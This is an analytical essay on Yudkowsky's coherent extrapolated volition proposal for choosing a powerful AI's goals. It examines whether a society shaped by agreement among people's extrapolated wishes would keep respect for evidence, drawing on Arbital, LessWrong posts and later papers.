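# Agreement among people's preferences as a basis for AI values, and whether rationality would survive it

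## The question and the ideas it rests on

The builders of a very capable AI have to give it a goal, and people disagree about what that goal should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in a paper of that name. Under CEV, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, and it would act only where those wishes agree.

Suppose an AI of this kind has to decide how a future society treats disputed claims of fact, such as whether a clinic may advertise a remedy that failed its trials. One possible rule is "believe what the evidence supports". Suppose most people accept this rule for bridges and brakes, but many of them set it aside for some belief they live by, and a few people dislike it outright. If the AI acts only on what all these people's wishes have in common, it might not keep the rule. Their attachment to evidence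 could be too uneven to count as a shared wish, while a comforting belief that hardly anyone opposes could qualify.

How serious that worry is depends on what CEV takes from people, which is not their opinions as they stand.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

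This case is easy because the better-informed Fred is so close to the real one. For a harder case, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and looks for his volition about how to program one. Fred would need years of education first, and might then reject much of what his people believe. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the real Fred and the educated one "distance". It is short if the real Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the result to him, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated volition is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as with a person who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none. Yudkowsky described all three measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

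People could abuse a doctrine that lets one party overrule another's stated choice in the name of what the other really wants. Yudkowsky rules it out almost entirely between human beings: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. He thinks a machine with enormous power is different. In his view, a genie that warns Fred, hears him insist, and then grants the wish that kills him has done something close to murder. So CEV does override what people say, because otherwise it would give Fred the empty box.

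### The definition, clause by clause

CEV is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", came closer to our own ideals, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. Yudkowsky calls his original wording poetic and explains each clause.

The diamond case illustrates "knew more". In principle, the AI models Fred's mind in detail, adds the missing knowledge, and sees what he then wants. It is harder to say how this works for a belief that someone is determined to keep. Yudkowsky considers a Fred who refuses to admit that the diamond could be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. He says only that this Fred's volition is muddled.

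"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week of thought he would find a simple method that he preferred.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" ranks some of a person's desires above others. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow hatred. If the AI extrapolates that hope, Fred repudiates the plan, so the AI does not count the killing as part of his volition. The clause presumably works in whatever direction people's ideals point. Extrapolation would make a woman more honest with herself about evidence if she wished to be, but it might make her less so if she wished instead for stronger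 faith.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" is there because people change one another's minds. An AI that extrapolated each person alone would mispredict who that person would become. It therefore has to predict arguments and friendships too, although it may leave out influences that people would judge worthless, such as trash television.

The rest of the definition restricts the AI to those parts of the extrapolation that converge and on which people's wishes reinforce each other. The AI counts only the desires that a person would want it to count. Yudkowsky calls the procedure an "initial dynamic" because the programmers write only the first version, and humanity's extrapolated wishes then determine whether and how it is rewritten or replaced.

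Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the conditions more starkly. Under these conditions, people now alive would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and have better control over themselves.

Knowledge and clear thinking are thus conditions on the people whose wishes the AI consults, but neither version lists them among the things the AI must afterwards preserve. The omission follows from the plan, because Yudkowsky insists in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the programmers do not put their own values into the AI. The code that finally runs should be whatever has "the most coherent support" across the positions humanity might reach on reflection. A programmer's love of evidence is also a personal value, so it gets no special treatment.

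A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* points out that the AI asks people's improved selves what their present, slower selves should want, rather than what the improved selves want for themselves. A person may likewise recommend a film that she has no desire to see again. This distinction helps defenders of CEV, because an improved Fred who reasons so well that he no longer needs a rule about evidence could still want the rule for Fred as he is.

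### Two meanings of "coherent"

The word "coherent" has two meanings in this literature, and an argument that slides from one to the other goes wrong quickly.

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), coherence mainly means agreement among people. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, once their preferences are extrapolated, might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while there may be no such agreement about the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of topping. Agreement comes in degrees, which depend on how many people want something, how strongly they want it, and how strongly others oppose it.

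Elsewhere, including in much of the technical writing on coherence, "coherent" means consistent and describes the beliefs or preferences of a single mind. Arbital has a pizza example for this too, in which a person prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no ranking of the three fits their choices. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the best-known argument for consistency, the Dutch book. A bookmaker can induce an agent to accept bets that together are certain to lose money if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the axioms of probability. The post stresses that this argument constrains only beliefs. Conditions on preferences, such as the transitivity that the pizza eater violates, need separate arguments. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also uses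 the word in this sense when it argues that an agent with incoherent preferences has incentives to reform them.

Neither agreement nor consistency guarantees the other. Two people with consistent preferences may want opposite things, and a million people could share the same circular preferences among pizzas. Respect for evidence is separate from both. A person's degrees of belief can satisfy every axiom of probability and still be far from the facts, and a whole population can agree on something false.

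CEV does connect the two senses, since Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among volitions that are not themselves muddled. In a later remark, which the Alignment Forum's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces, he explained that the name means "the FAI should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition. It does not imply that the volition will be coherent. FAI is short for Friendly AI, his term for an AI with a goal that is good for humanity. Where a volition could settle in several different ways, the AI keeps acceptable options open and does not choose among them. The remark concerns a single extrapolated human, so the restriction applies within one person as well as between people.

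Yudkowsky accepts that the AI might find nothing that humanity as a whole can be said to want, and he rules out forcing an answer in that case. So if people's extrapolated wishes about the evidence rule conflict, the AI does not abolish the rule, but it has no instruction to defend it either. Whether the rule survives then depends on other events in the world.

### Belief, wish and value

Fred wants the diamond and believes it is in box A. Whether having it would be good for him is a separate question, about value. CEV replaces Fred's belief with what the AI knows, works out what he would then want, and acts on that without consulting any independent list of what is valuable.

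CEV is close to a family of philosophical views called ideal-advisor theories, on which, roughly, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would advise. Writing on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author compare the two and conclude that CEV may escape some of the standard objections, because it is an epistemic proposal about how to find out what is valuable, not a metaphysical one about what value is. Arbital pairs CEV with a bolder theory, on which "What is right?" simply means "What would an idealised version of me want?" Someone who accepts CEV only as a method of discovery can still object that the method might miss something valuable, such as concern for truth. That objection is much weaker on the bolder theory, because if the critic's own idealised self would not want the thing, the critic was wrong to call it right.

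Rationality also comes in more than one kind. Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs according to the evidence. Its usual formal version is a rule called conditionalization. After learning evidence E, a person's new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal their previous confidence in H on the supposition that E is true.

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

*There are no coherence theorems* also states a second Dutch book argument, which shows that an agent who updates by any other rule is open to a sure loss. Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. Fred is instrumentally rational when he asks for box A, because he guesses that this will get him the diamond. Whether he is epistemically rational depends on what led him to guess A. The two kinds of rationality can conflict. A widow who would be miserable without her belief that she will meet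 her husband again has an instrumental reason to avoid evidence against it.

Caring about evidence is a wish or a value, not a belief about the world. This matters for CEV because correcting all of Fred's beliefs would not necessarily make him want true beliefs for their own sake, or want other people to have them.

### What "losing rationality" could mean

People who fear that our rationality would not survive CEV could mean any of three things. Future people might stop caring whether their beliefs fit the evidence. Society might stop using evidence as a public standard, so that courts, schools and hospitals settled questions of fact some other way, whatever individuals thought in private. Or the AI itself might reason badly, get its facts wrong and mispredict what people want.

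The dispute is about people and their public standards. CEV presupposes that the AI reasons well. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation framed so that approximating its result is a factual question that "simple Bayesian intelligence" can handle, meaning an intelligence that revises its probabilities by the rule above. Arbital also argues that people could agree in advance on how the AI should reason. In its example, two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, have estimates of the electron's mass that differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would object to a figure in between. They might still agree to give the AI probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, and let it work out the mass.

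But an AI can follow evidence very well without caring whether anyone else does. In one of Yudkowsky's standard examples of disaster, an AI trained to make humans smile covers the solar system in tiny smiling faces, which would require an excellent grasp of physics. Similarly, an AI running CEV could reason without error, conclude that informed people want a society in which evidence has no special standing, and help them build one.

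People's wishes can still affect the AI's own reasoning in one way, because the initial dynamic can replace itself. Yudkowsky allows that the successor might be another superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution or a god. Extrapolated humanity could in principle choose a successor that weighs evidence poorly. This seems the least likely of the three losses, because a machine that gets the facts wrong would serve nearly any wish badly, and people who knew more would presumably see that.

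### A goal without a method

CEV is a sketch of a goal, with no method for achieving it. Yudkowsky warns near the end of the 2004 text that "it doesn't say how to do it," and he describes the central step only as the AI doing "something complicated" with a hypothetical person's brain state to produce a volition. Arbital acknowledges that even phrases like "know more" look complicated and value-laden, and treats CEV as unsuitable for the first advanced AI anyone builds. In a note he added there in 2023, Yudkowsky doubts that unenhanced humans should try to implement CEV at all.

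Yudkowsky wrote in May 2004 that his text should stay current until late June, but he then added an update saying it had lasted two days. He had failed to separate two purposes of CEV, as a procedure for finding out what people want and as a pleasant world to live in. He decided that his rules linking the AI's influence to the degree of agreement belonged to the pleasant world, because a procedure that began with them might never gather enough agreement to improve itself. He thought the text still "isn't too far from the mark" and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Objections to the definition of CEV therefore still apply after the update, but objections that depend on his exact rules for weighing agreement concern something he had already given a smaller role.

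Nobody has run CEV, so claims about how it would affect rationality are inferred from its definition or from similar cases. Yudkowsky discouraged guesses about its output. On SL4, the mailing list where people discussed his work, he announced that he would charge people $10 to argue for 48 hours about what CEV would decide, or $1,000 to argue until the Singularity, but nothing to point out a problem.

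## The case for building on what people's wishes share

Yudkowsky's reluctance to guess what CEV would decide fits the way he argues for it. His case is mostly about who should choose the goals of a very powerful AI, and much less about which goals would result. He thinks anyone short of humanity as a whole who made that choice would be taking power over everyone else without any right to it.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a forerunner of its own work on AI and human flourishing. It restates CEV's starting premise that people today are probably confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive, so building an AI around their current wishes would be a mistake. However, the paper does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. CEV does not require such an endpoint either, but it does require people's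 improved wishes to overlap somewhere.

### Who gets to choose

Yudkowsky calls the programmers who write the first version of the AI "ordinary shmucks" and says they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He admits that they will have a large influence anyway, because handing the decision to humanity is also a decision. But they can still avoid building in their own tastes. Arbital gives the example of a programmer who has the AI give everyone a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat. He is being a jerk to everyone who doesn't want one, even though he isn't being selfish.

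There is a practical reason too. Yudkowsky pictures human values as a sum of hundreds of terms, which he numbers up to 245 for illustration:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

A programmer who writes ten principles into the AI gives it rough copies of the first ten terms. The copies will not match exactly, and the AI will ignore the other 235 altogether. It might keep people safe, for example, and take away their liberty. (Yudkowsky concedes that human minds do not really run on a utility function.)

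This is a good argument against replacing human values with a short list. It is weaker against someone who would let coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gather all of those values and then protect one of them, such as respect for evidence. Yudkowsky responds to a similar request, for a bill of rights, by saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes will produce a bill of rights, but he refuses to put one in the initial dynamic.

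He also refuses to give wise people a larger vote. The extrapolation is already meant to work out what people would want if they were wiser, and programmers who defined wisdom themselves would be taking over the world by proxy. So CEV cannot favor people who reason well unless humanity's extrapolated wish is that it should.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He thought they would almost certainly fail technically and destroy everything, as most programmers would. He then imagined an extraordinary team that could succeed. Its members have studied Bayesian decision theory, know they are not wise, and fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake, but otherwise keep all of al-Qaeda's morals.

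Yudkowsky imagines a group of Muslims, one of whom asks what they could tell an atheistic American Jew who was writing the AI, to save the future from his errors. He would not listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an. They need advice so general that he would give them the same advice. They might tell him to distrust his present self and work out what he would want if he knew more and thought better. They cannot tell him to consult only Muslims, so they tell him to consult the whole world. Only a quarter of the world is Muslim, but they expect the rest to accept Islam once the AI extrapolates far enough. Yudkowsky casts himself as the atheist and says he follows this advice.

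In Yudkowsky's story, the two sides agree only on a procedure. Each expects it to vindicate them, and at least one is wrong. He says he does not know whether two projects that were careful enough would still have something to fight over. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, read the story as ending in more agreement than this, with both sides discovering that they agree on a single extrapolated volition of humankind. They object that it reduces moral disagreement to misunderstanding.

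Their agreement also depends on their not seeing the result. Yudkowsky would not want the terrorists to find out that everyone ends up an atheist, since they might be tempted to interfere. Arbital likewise notes that the two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass will find it easier to agree on a method before the AI produces an answer. People who love evidence are in much the same position as the terrorists. If they are sure that anyone who learned and thought enough would come to value evidence, they lose nothing by accepting CEV. If they doubt it, the story may persuade them that CEV is fair, but it gives them no reason to expect to like the outcome.

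The story is also limited because both sides already reason well, since a team that could not weigh evidence would never get a working AI. It therefore shows little about people who disagree over what counts as a good argument. Leibo and colleagues think such people are common. In their view, a community's epistemic norms, meaning its rules about which arguments to accept, vary between cultures and over time, as other norms do.

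### A motive to fight, and room to grow

If the AI favors nobody, people should have less reason to fight over it. In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and ignore Bob's. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she has to convince them that her extrapolated volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is. They might as well then ask the AI to extrapolate everyone's volition. Counting all living people equally is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out.

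An unsigned comment under the Arbital entry disputes this. A rich person may think votes should be weighted by present influence, and other people may want to count the dead, future generations, or any creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate. Equal votes would also sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the purpose is to prevent a fight, the commenter says, it would be more natural to give each party enough influence that it has no incentive to defect. Enormous wealth would not remove the problem, because many people care about what happens in the world as a whole, not just in their own lives.

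The comment seems right about incentives. Arbital's later additions explain why CEV should include all living people but leave out animals and the dead, who cannot protest and whom extrapolated humanity could always choose to include. They do not explain why a powerful investor would accept one vote in eight billion. Equal votes may be the fairest rule available, but that moral argument won't necessarily prevent conflict.

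Yudkowsky has a stronger argument from moral growth. Arbital asks how the ancient Greeks should have programmed a superintelligence. If they had written in their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants could not have changed it. Yudkowsky notes that many Americans still remembered segregated buses when he wrote, and he expects later generations to be just as shocked by something that seems normal now. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school, and "not knowing the basic laws of physics".

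The AI should not follow every change in opinion, since a change can be for the worse. Arbital suggests counting a change in moral belief as progress if it would come from learning new facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. These all improve how people form their views, so a defender of CEV can say that its standard for how people should grow already includes respect for truth.

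Giving each person what their own extrapolated self wants would be simpler, since it requires no agreement. Yudkowsky thinks this could be a reasonable place to end up but a bad place to start. A collective procedure can be used to switch to an individual one, but not the reverse, so programmers who started with an individual procedure would have to settle permanently, on their first attempt, who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. In his example, a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own volition might never let it grow into one. Similarly, somebody has to settle public standards of evidence for more than one person at a time, because parents, courts and schools affect people who never chose them.

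### How agreement is scored

In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky says the AI should give a widely shared wish more weight if people hold it with stronger emotion or on the basis of a more settled philosophy, and give opposition to it less weight if that opposition is muddled. He gives no formula, but he says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. If we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, each person in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much.

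Countering a wish is easier than establishing one. The 10% can stop the AI from treating the majority's wish as humanity's, but they do not automatically get what they want. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially if what it prevents is narrow and specific. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. This would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. The further the AI extrapolates, and the less certain the result, the more it should limit itself to warnings.

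Arbital later described a similar protection for minorities using the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for deciding between rival moral theories. Each theory has a delegate with limited influence, who can use most of it on the one decision they care about. If the delegates represented people instead, vegans would not have to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

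People who care about evidence could hope for the same protection. If most of humanity didn't care whether courts follow evidence, a committed minority might still block a specific plan, such as replacing the courts with oracles. The rules help them less against a slow loss of interest in evidence, which could happen in many different ways. They would also need much broader agreement before the AI would actively promote respect for evidence. Other minorities could use the same veto to block a rule that courts follow evidence.

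This protection became less secure when Yudkowsky demoted the rules to auxiliary ones in his update. He now thought that a strong enough win might require rewriting the initial dynamic entirely. A minority could then lose the rule that gave it a veto.

### Why improved wishes might agree

The scoring rules are of little use if people's extrapolated wishes have almost nothing in common. Yudkowsky gives two kinds of reasons to think these wishes have more in common than politics suggests.

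Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) corrects for several sources of disagreement. People often disagree because somebody has made a mistake. Two people who want the same diamond may argue over which box to open, but they will stop once they know where it is. Others disagree because they have found poor solutions to a problem, and would choose the same one if they thought longer. Still others act on impulses they would like to be rid of, or make decisions they would not want an extrapolation of their wishes to include.

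The general assumption behind this case is that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability end up with the same beliefs and values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They consider it optional, like geometry's axiom about parallel lines, which can be replaced without contradiction, and they also doubt that it is true. They think some disagreements persist however much education and time people have, and evidence from real groups can partly test this claim.

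They still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from disputes between incompatible values, so they differ from Yudkowsky mainly over how many disputes are of each kind. Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. If there is a fact about this, an AI that knew it could correct at least one side. But people also disagree about whether a fair division gives everyone the same, gives most to those in need, or rewards effort, and it is hard to think of a missing fact that would make them agree.

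People can even come to disagree as they learn more. Two neighbors may both support a dam because they believe it will make electricity cheaper. If they learn that it won't change the price but will bring jobs and flood a valley, one may still support it for the jobs while the other opposes it to protect the valley.

Better thinking is most likely to produce agreement when people already share a goal and need only find the best way to reach it, as with the ropes and the banana. When they don't share a goal, they may use their extra intelligence to defend what they already wanted. Leibo and colleagues observe in the 2024 paper that people constantly invent new ways to build a defensible argument for a conclusion they started with. But CEV includes self-knowledge, which should expose some of this. Removing unwanted impulses brings people together only if their ideals are similar.

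The other reason is that when people's wishes are combined, their goodwill adds up and their hatreds cancel out. In Yudkowsky's examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so their hatreds pull in opposite directions. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, like the photons in a laser.

The comparison works for two groups of similar size that hate each other, but not when almost everyone despises the same small group, because then the hatreds add up too. The small group would have to rely on its veto. Goodwill adds up only if people agree about what is good for others, and even the al-Qaeda programmers in the story presumably think they wish humanity well.

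Hatred can also gain from the way people bargain. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to Bostrom's original parliament, in which each delegate would have an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining failed. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the rest of humanity can expect this from a breakdown:

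0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A breakdown in bargaining is then slightly worse for the other 99% than a future worth nothing, so the 1% can demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining should not start from a random dictator. Changing the starting point removes this problem, but it also means that whether hatreds cancel depends on the bargaining rules as well as on the people.

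Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 text that extrapolation seeks out the light in human nature, then added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He also considered that most people might lack the kindness he was counting on. They might also lack a love of evidence.

### When wishes do not agree

CEV does not require people to agree about everything. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only emergency help from it, and he thought this would be easier to predict than any individual's whole future. An approximate extrapolation might show with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal, which he thought could be enough to write the next procedure.

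Where wishes conflict, the AI leaves people's options open. If the extrapolation as a whole becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and harmlessly. Arbital adds that if an extrapolation found no agreement at all, even about whether people want to live, the programmers should first suspect their definition of "want", since an AI could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like.

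Yudkowsky would let the programmers try different plausible definitions until one produced agreement. Because this could manufacture agreement, he limits the search to a few options, such as how far to extrapolate, and requires the programmers to stop at a satisfactory result rather than look for the best one. Arbital warns that even a dozen attempts would be too many, because the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

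Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also responds to the objection that CEV requires too much agreement. He says that people who disagree can live together if there are enough resources. For example, two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. The AI therefore has to find an outcome that satisfies everyone, but does not have to make them think alike.

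Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a harder goal, a future close to the best possible one. Unless such a future is easy to reach, the essay argues, the most likely route is for some people to converge at least partly on the right values, then trade and compromise with the rest. It argues that this would work only under the right conditions.

The apples are a good answer for things people can have separately, but less helpful for a rule they have to share. A believer and a skeptic can each have their own books and Sunday mornings, and a rich enough society might even let them live in separate towns. But if one sues the other, a court has to decide the case for both of them, by evidence or by some other method. Leibo and colleagues would turn here to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, since these let people live together without agreeing. But the evidence rule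 is partly about how such institutions settle questions of fact, so people who disagree about it may not trust the court either.

### The Last Judge

CEV might also run as designed and produce something terrible. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. He left open whether the AI would need one, pending further theory.

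Yudkowsky would let the judge reject an outcome but not ask for changes, because a person who could adjust the outcome until they liked it would be choosing humanity's future. Even a veto gives the judge some control if the programmers can try again after each refusal. Choosing among three outcomes gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence, which Yudkowsky was willing to allow. He would be extremely reluctant to see the programmers go through sixteen outcomes.

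It is also hard to judge the future well. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expects that something about a good future would horrify us too. Arbital gives a similar example in which the Greeks might reject the future they see because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refused to look, a mistake in their AI's design might turn their world into paperclips. To limit the temptation to meddle, Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nobody else learns anything.

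A more elaborate version on Arbital replaces the judge with the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors, which can only approve or reject humanity's CEV. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had the power. A second vote follows, and if the result is rejected again, the AI shuts down. The second extrapolation removes only selfishness, so it would not correct a humanity that was kind but had stopped caring about evidence.

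A judge who saw such a society would have to decide whether its members had outgrown the evidence rule or lost something they needed, and a yes-or-no verdict gives the judge no way to express doubt. Refusing could also do harm. Yudkowsky says humanity would be no worse off than before if the programmers stopped, but he also expected less careful projects to build an AI that kills everyone. He thought that after several failed attempts it might be better to keep trying than to "give up and let humanity perish".

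## The objection that rationality would drop out

A Last Judge can veto a bad future only if it looks bad, and a society that had stopped caring about evidence might look fine. Its people could be kind, healthy and content without ever having voted to abolish anything. The argument that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could lead there has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI promotes something on humanity's behalf only if people's extrapolated wishes agree on it strongly and clearly, and few people strongly oppose it.
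2. Even after extrapolation, people would differ in how far they want beliefs to follow the evidence when the evidence is unwelcome, and some would be against it.
3. So the AI might not promote respect for evidence.

To conclude that society would end up without rationality, a critic also has to assume that respect for evidence fades when nobody powerful defends it. That seems plausible for habits that adults have to teach children, such as doubting a claim they would like to be true, but less plausible for checking whether a bridge will hold.

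The premise about agreement comes almost straight from the definition of CEV, though Arbital has the AI act to whatever extent "most existing humans" would want the same things, which sounds easier to satisfy than the strong agreement that Yudkowsky requires. The stricter version can fail even when supporters far outnumber opponents. Suppose 70% of people mildly want public bodies to follow the evidence, and 15% oppose this five times as strongly. If we again multiply numbers by strength, the opponents are slightly ahead:

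support: 70 × 1 = 70

opposition: 15 × 5 = 75

If the AI discounted the opposition by one fifth for being muddled, the opposition would fall to 60, but 70 against 60 is still hardly strong agreement.

The objection therefore depends mostly on the premise that people would still differ after extrapolation. CEV uses the preferences people would have if they knew what the AI knows and had thought about it for much longer, so the critic has to show that the difference would remain under those conditions. The critic can easily find people today who ignore evidence they dislike, but their current preferences don't establish this.

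A person's preferences can also change with the situation. *Troubles with CEV Part1*, a LessWrong post that collects objections to the proposal, gives the example of a chocolate that is worth 3 to someone now, 5 while they are eating it, and 0 when they reflect on how short the pleasure was and how long the fat will stay. Similarly, an engineer may insist on evidence at work and not want to hear it at her father's bedside. A commenter replies that an extrapolated person could enter each of these states in turn and weigh them all. After doing so, the engineer might well still want evidence at work and comfort at the bedside.

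If many people reached that verdict, the AI would find plenty of agreement that beliefs about bridges, brakes and drug doses should follow the evidence, but would not find agreement that all beliefs should. The objection is most convincing as a prediction that the general rule would drop out and only rules for particular subjects would remain.

### Errors and values

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to bring people's preferences closer together, partly because it corrects their errors. Some of his critics reply that many of the wishes he hopes to correct are not errors. Someone may object to how his neighbors live simply because he doesn't want people to live that way, not because he expects it to do harm. If so, learning more facts would not change his mind.

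The same could be true of attitudes to evidence. Suppose the police accuse a man's brother of theft, and the man thinks loyalty requires him to believe in his brother's innocence. He may know exactly how strong the evidence is and still think a good brother would ignore it. Even if he knew more, including whether his brother is a thief, he would not obviously know how much loyalty should count.

One test is to remove the false belief and see whether the wish disappears too. If a man despises unbelievers because he thinks God commands it, he may well stop once he learns there is no such command. If he still despised them, his contempt would be a value of his own. An AI running CEV could perform this test in principle. Until one does, defenders and critics can only guess how many wishes would survive it.

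A religious wish that passed would not always threaten rationality. For example, a believer who learned that his god did not exist might ask the AI to create one, and he could do so while fully accepting the evidence.

One commenter on *Troubles with CEV Part1* supposes that al-Qaeda terrorists are often poor and illiterate, and would choose differently if they knew more about the world. Another replies that terrorists tend to be better educated and wealthier than other people, and mentions bin Laden, the son of a billionaire. If the second commenter is right, schooling alone does not remove such views. But CEV would give people much more than schooling, so we can't infer from this exchange what terrorists would want in the end.

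There is also reason to expect extrapolation to increase support for evidence, since people who believe what suits them may wish they didn't. *Troubles with CEV Part1* criticizes CEV for ignoring wishes of this kind. The philosopher David Lewis identified our values with such wishes, as the things we want to want. In the post's version of the diamond story, Fred knows that the diamond comes from a region at war. He hates bloodshed and would like not to want such a diamond, but he does. According to the post, CEV would still give him the box with the diamond.

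This objection seems unfair to CEV, since the clause "were more the people we wished we were" is meant for such cases. The AI should count someone who is ashamed of their wishful thinking as favoring reliance on evidence, at least if the shame is sincere. One commenter suspects that a wish to want something is "just hot air" if it has no effect even in a person's most rational moments. Many people who profess to love truth may have only this kind of ineffective wish.

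### Leaving out the superstitious

Some critics would leave superstitious or vengeful people out of the extrapolation. They argue that this would hardly change the result if extrapolation cures superstition, and would prevent a disaster if it doesn't.

Superstitious people would have good reason to fight the project if it left them out, and the al-Qaeda programmers could use the same reasoning to leave out atheists. The project's programmers would also have to decide who is superstitious using their own unimproved judgment, which CEV was supposed to avoid.

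In Yudkowsky's list of questions and answers, a questioner suggests that the best goal for humanity may belong to a rare individual or a small group. Yudkowsky asks how the AI would recognize such people. He illustrates the difficulty with an invented quality, "flongy". We cannot ask how someone would define flongy if they were flongier, because we would need the definition first. Wisdom raises the same problem, but we can ask what someone would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. We can then ask the slightly wiser person who results the same question, and keep repeating the process while tracking how far we have moved from the original person.

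If wise people do care about evidence, that concern should emerge after a few rounds without anyone selecting such people in advance. Someone who values evidence but expects this not to happen has to explain why. The extrapolation may have gone wrong, or caring about evidence may be less central to wisdom than they think.

### Too little rationality, or too much

*Troubles with CEV Part1* also argues that the search for agreement could strip away almost everything civilized. It compares a person's wishes to an onion. If the AI removes each layer on which people disagree, it may find agreement only at the biological core, the wishes to eat, survive and reproduce. The post calls this being "Defeated by Evolution". Respect for evidence would be among the first layers removed, because people acquire it late and from particular teachers.

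The onion comparison would fit CEV if it kept only what literally everyone shares, but CEV is less strict than that, and people can agree on something civilized for different reasons. The AI also does not have to make a complete plan for the future from whatever they agree on. If people agreed only that they wanted to eat and survive, it could feed and protect them and leave the rest of their lives alone. But the evidence rule would still be unprotected.

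*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises nearly the opposite objection, that extrapolation would make people so rational that they would no longer be themselves. People developed the rules of rationality to help them get what they want, but according to the post, learning these rules also changes what they want. A hunter who set out to feed his tribe might end up wanting to end poverty in a country he had never heard of. It is hard to say how much of the new wish was his and how much came from the rules.

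The post's other example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. Someone who would have cooperated might learn game theory and decide to betray. The question in the post is whether learning helped her reach her goal or removed it. A commenter answers that game theory should change her mind only if it shows her a better way to get what she already wants. If she cared about the other player, she can learn game theory and still cooperate. She has misunderstood the theory if she betrays him because she thinks it requires her to.

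I think the commenter is right about this case, but the post's more general point is harder to answer. The post argues that there is no set of values a person "really" has, since a forager and a computer scientist want different things mostly because they live in different places. If so, a love of evidence also depends on circumstances. Another commenter replies that this makes the problem harder but not meaningless, since we can ask what principles people would want to follow in each set of circumstances. But an AI that changed everyone's circumstances could still change how much people cared about evidence, including those who care about it a great deal today.

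### If only 20% cared

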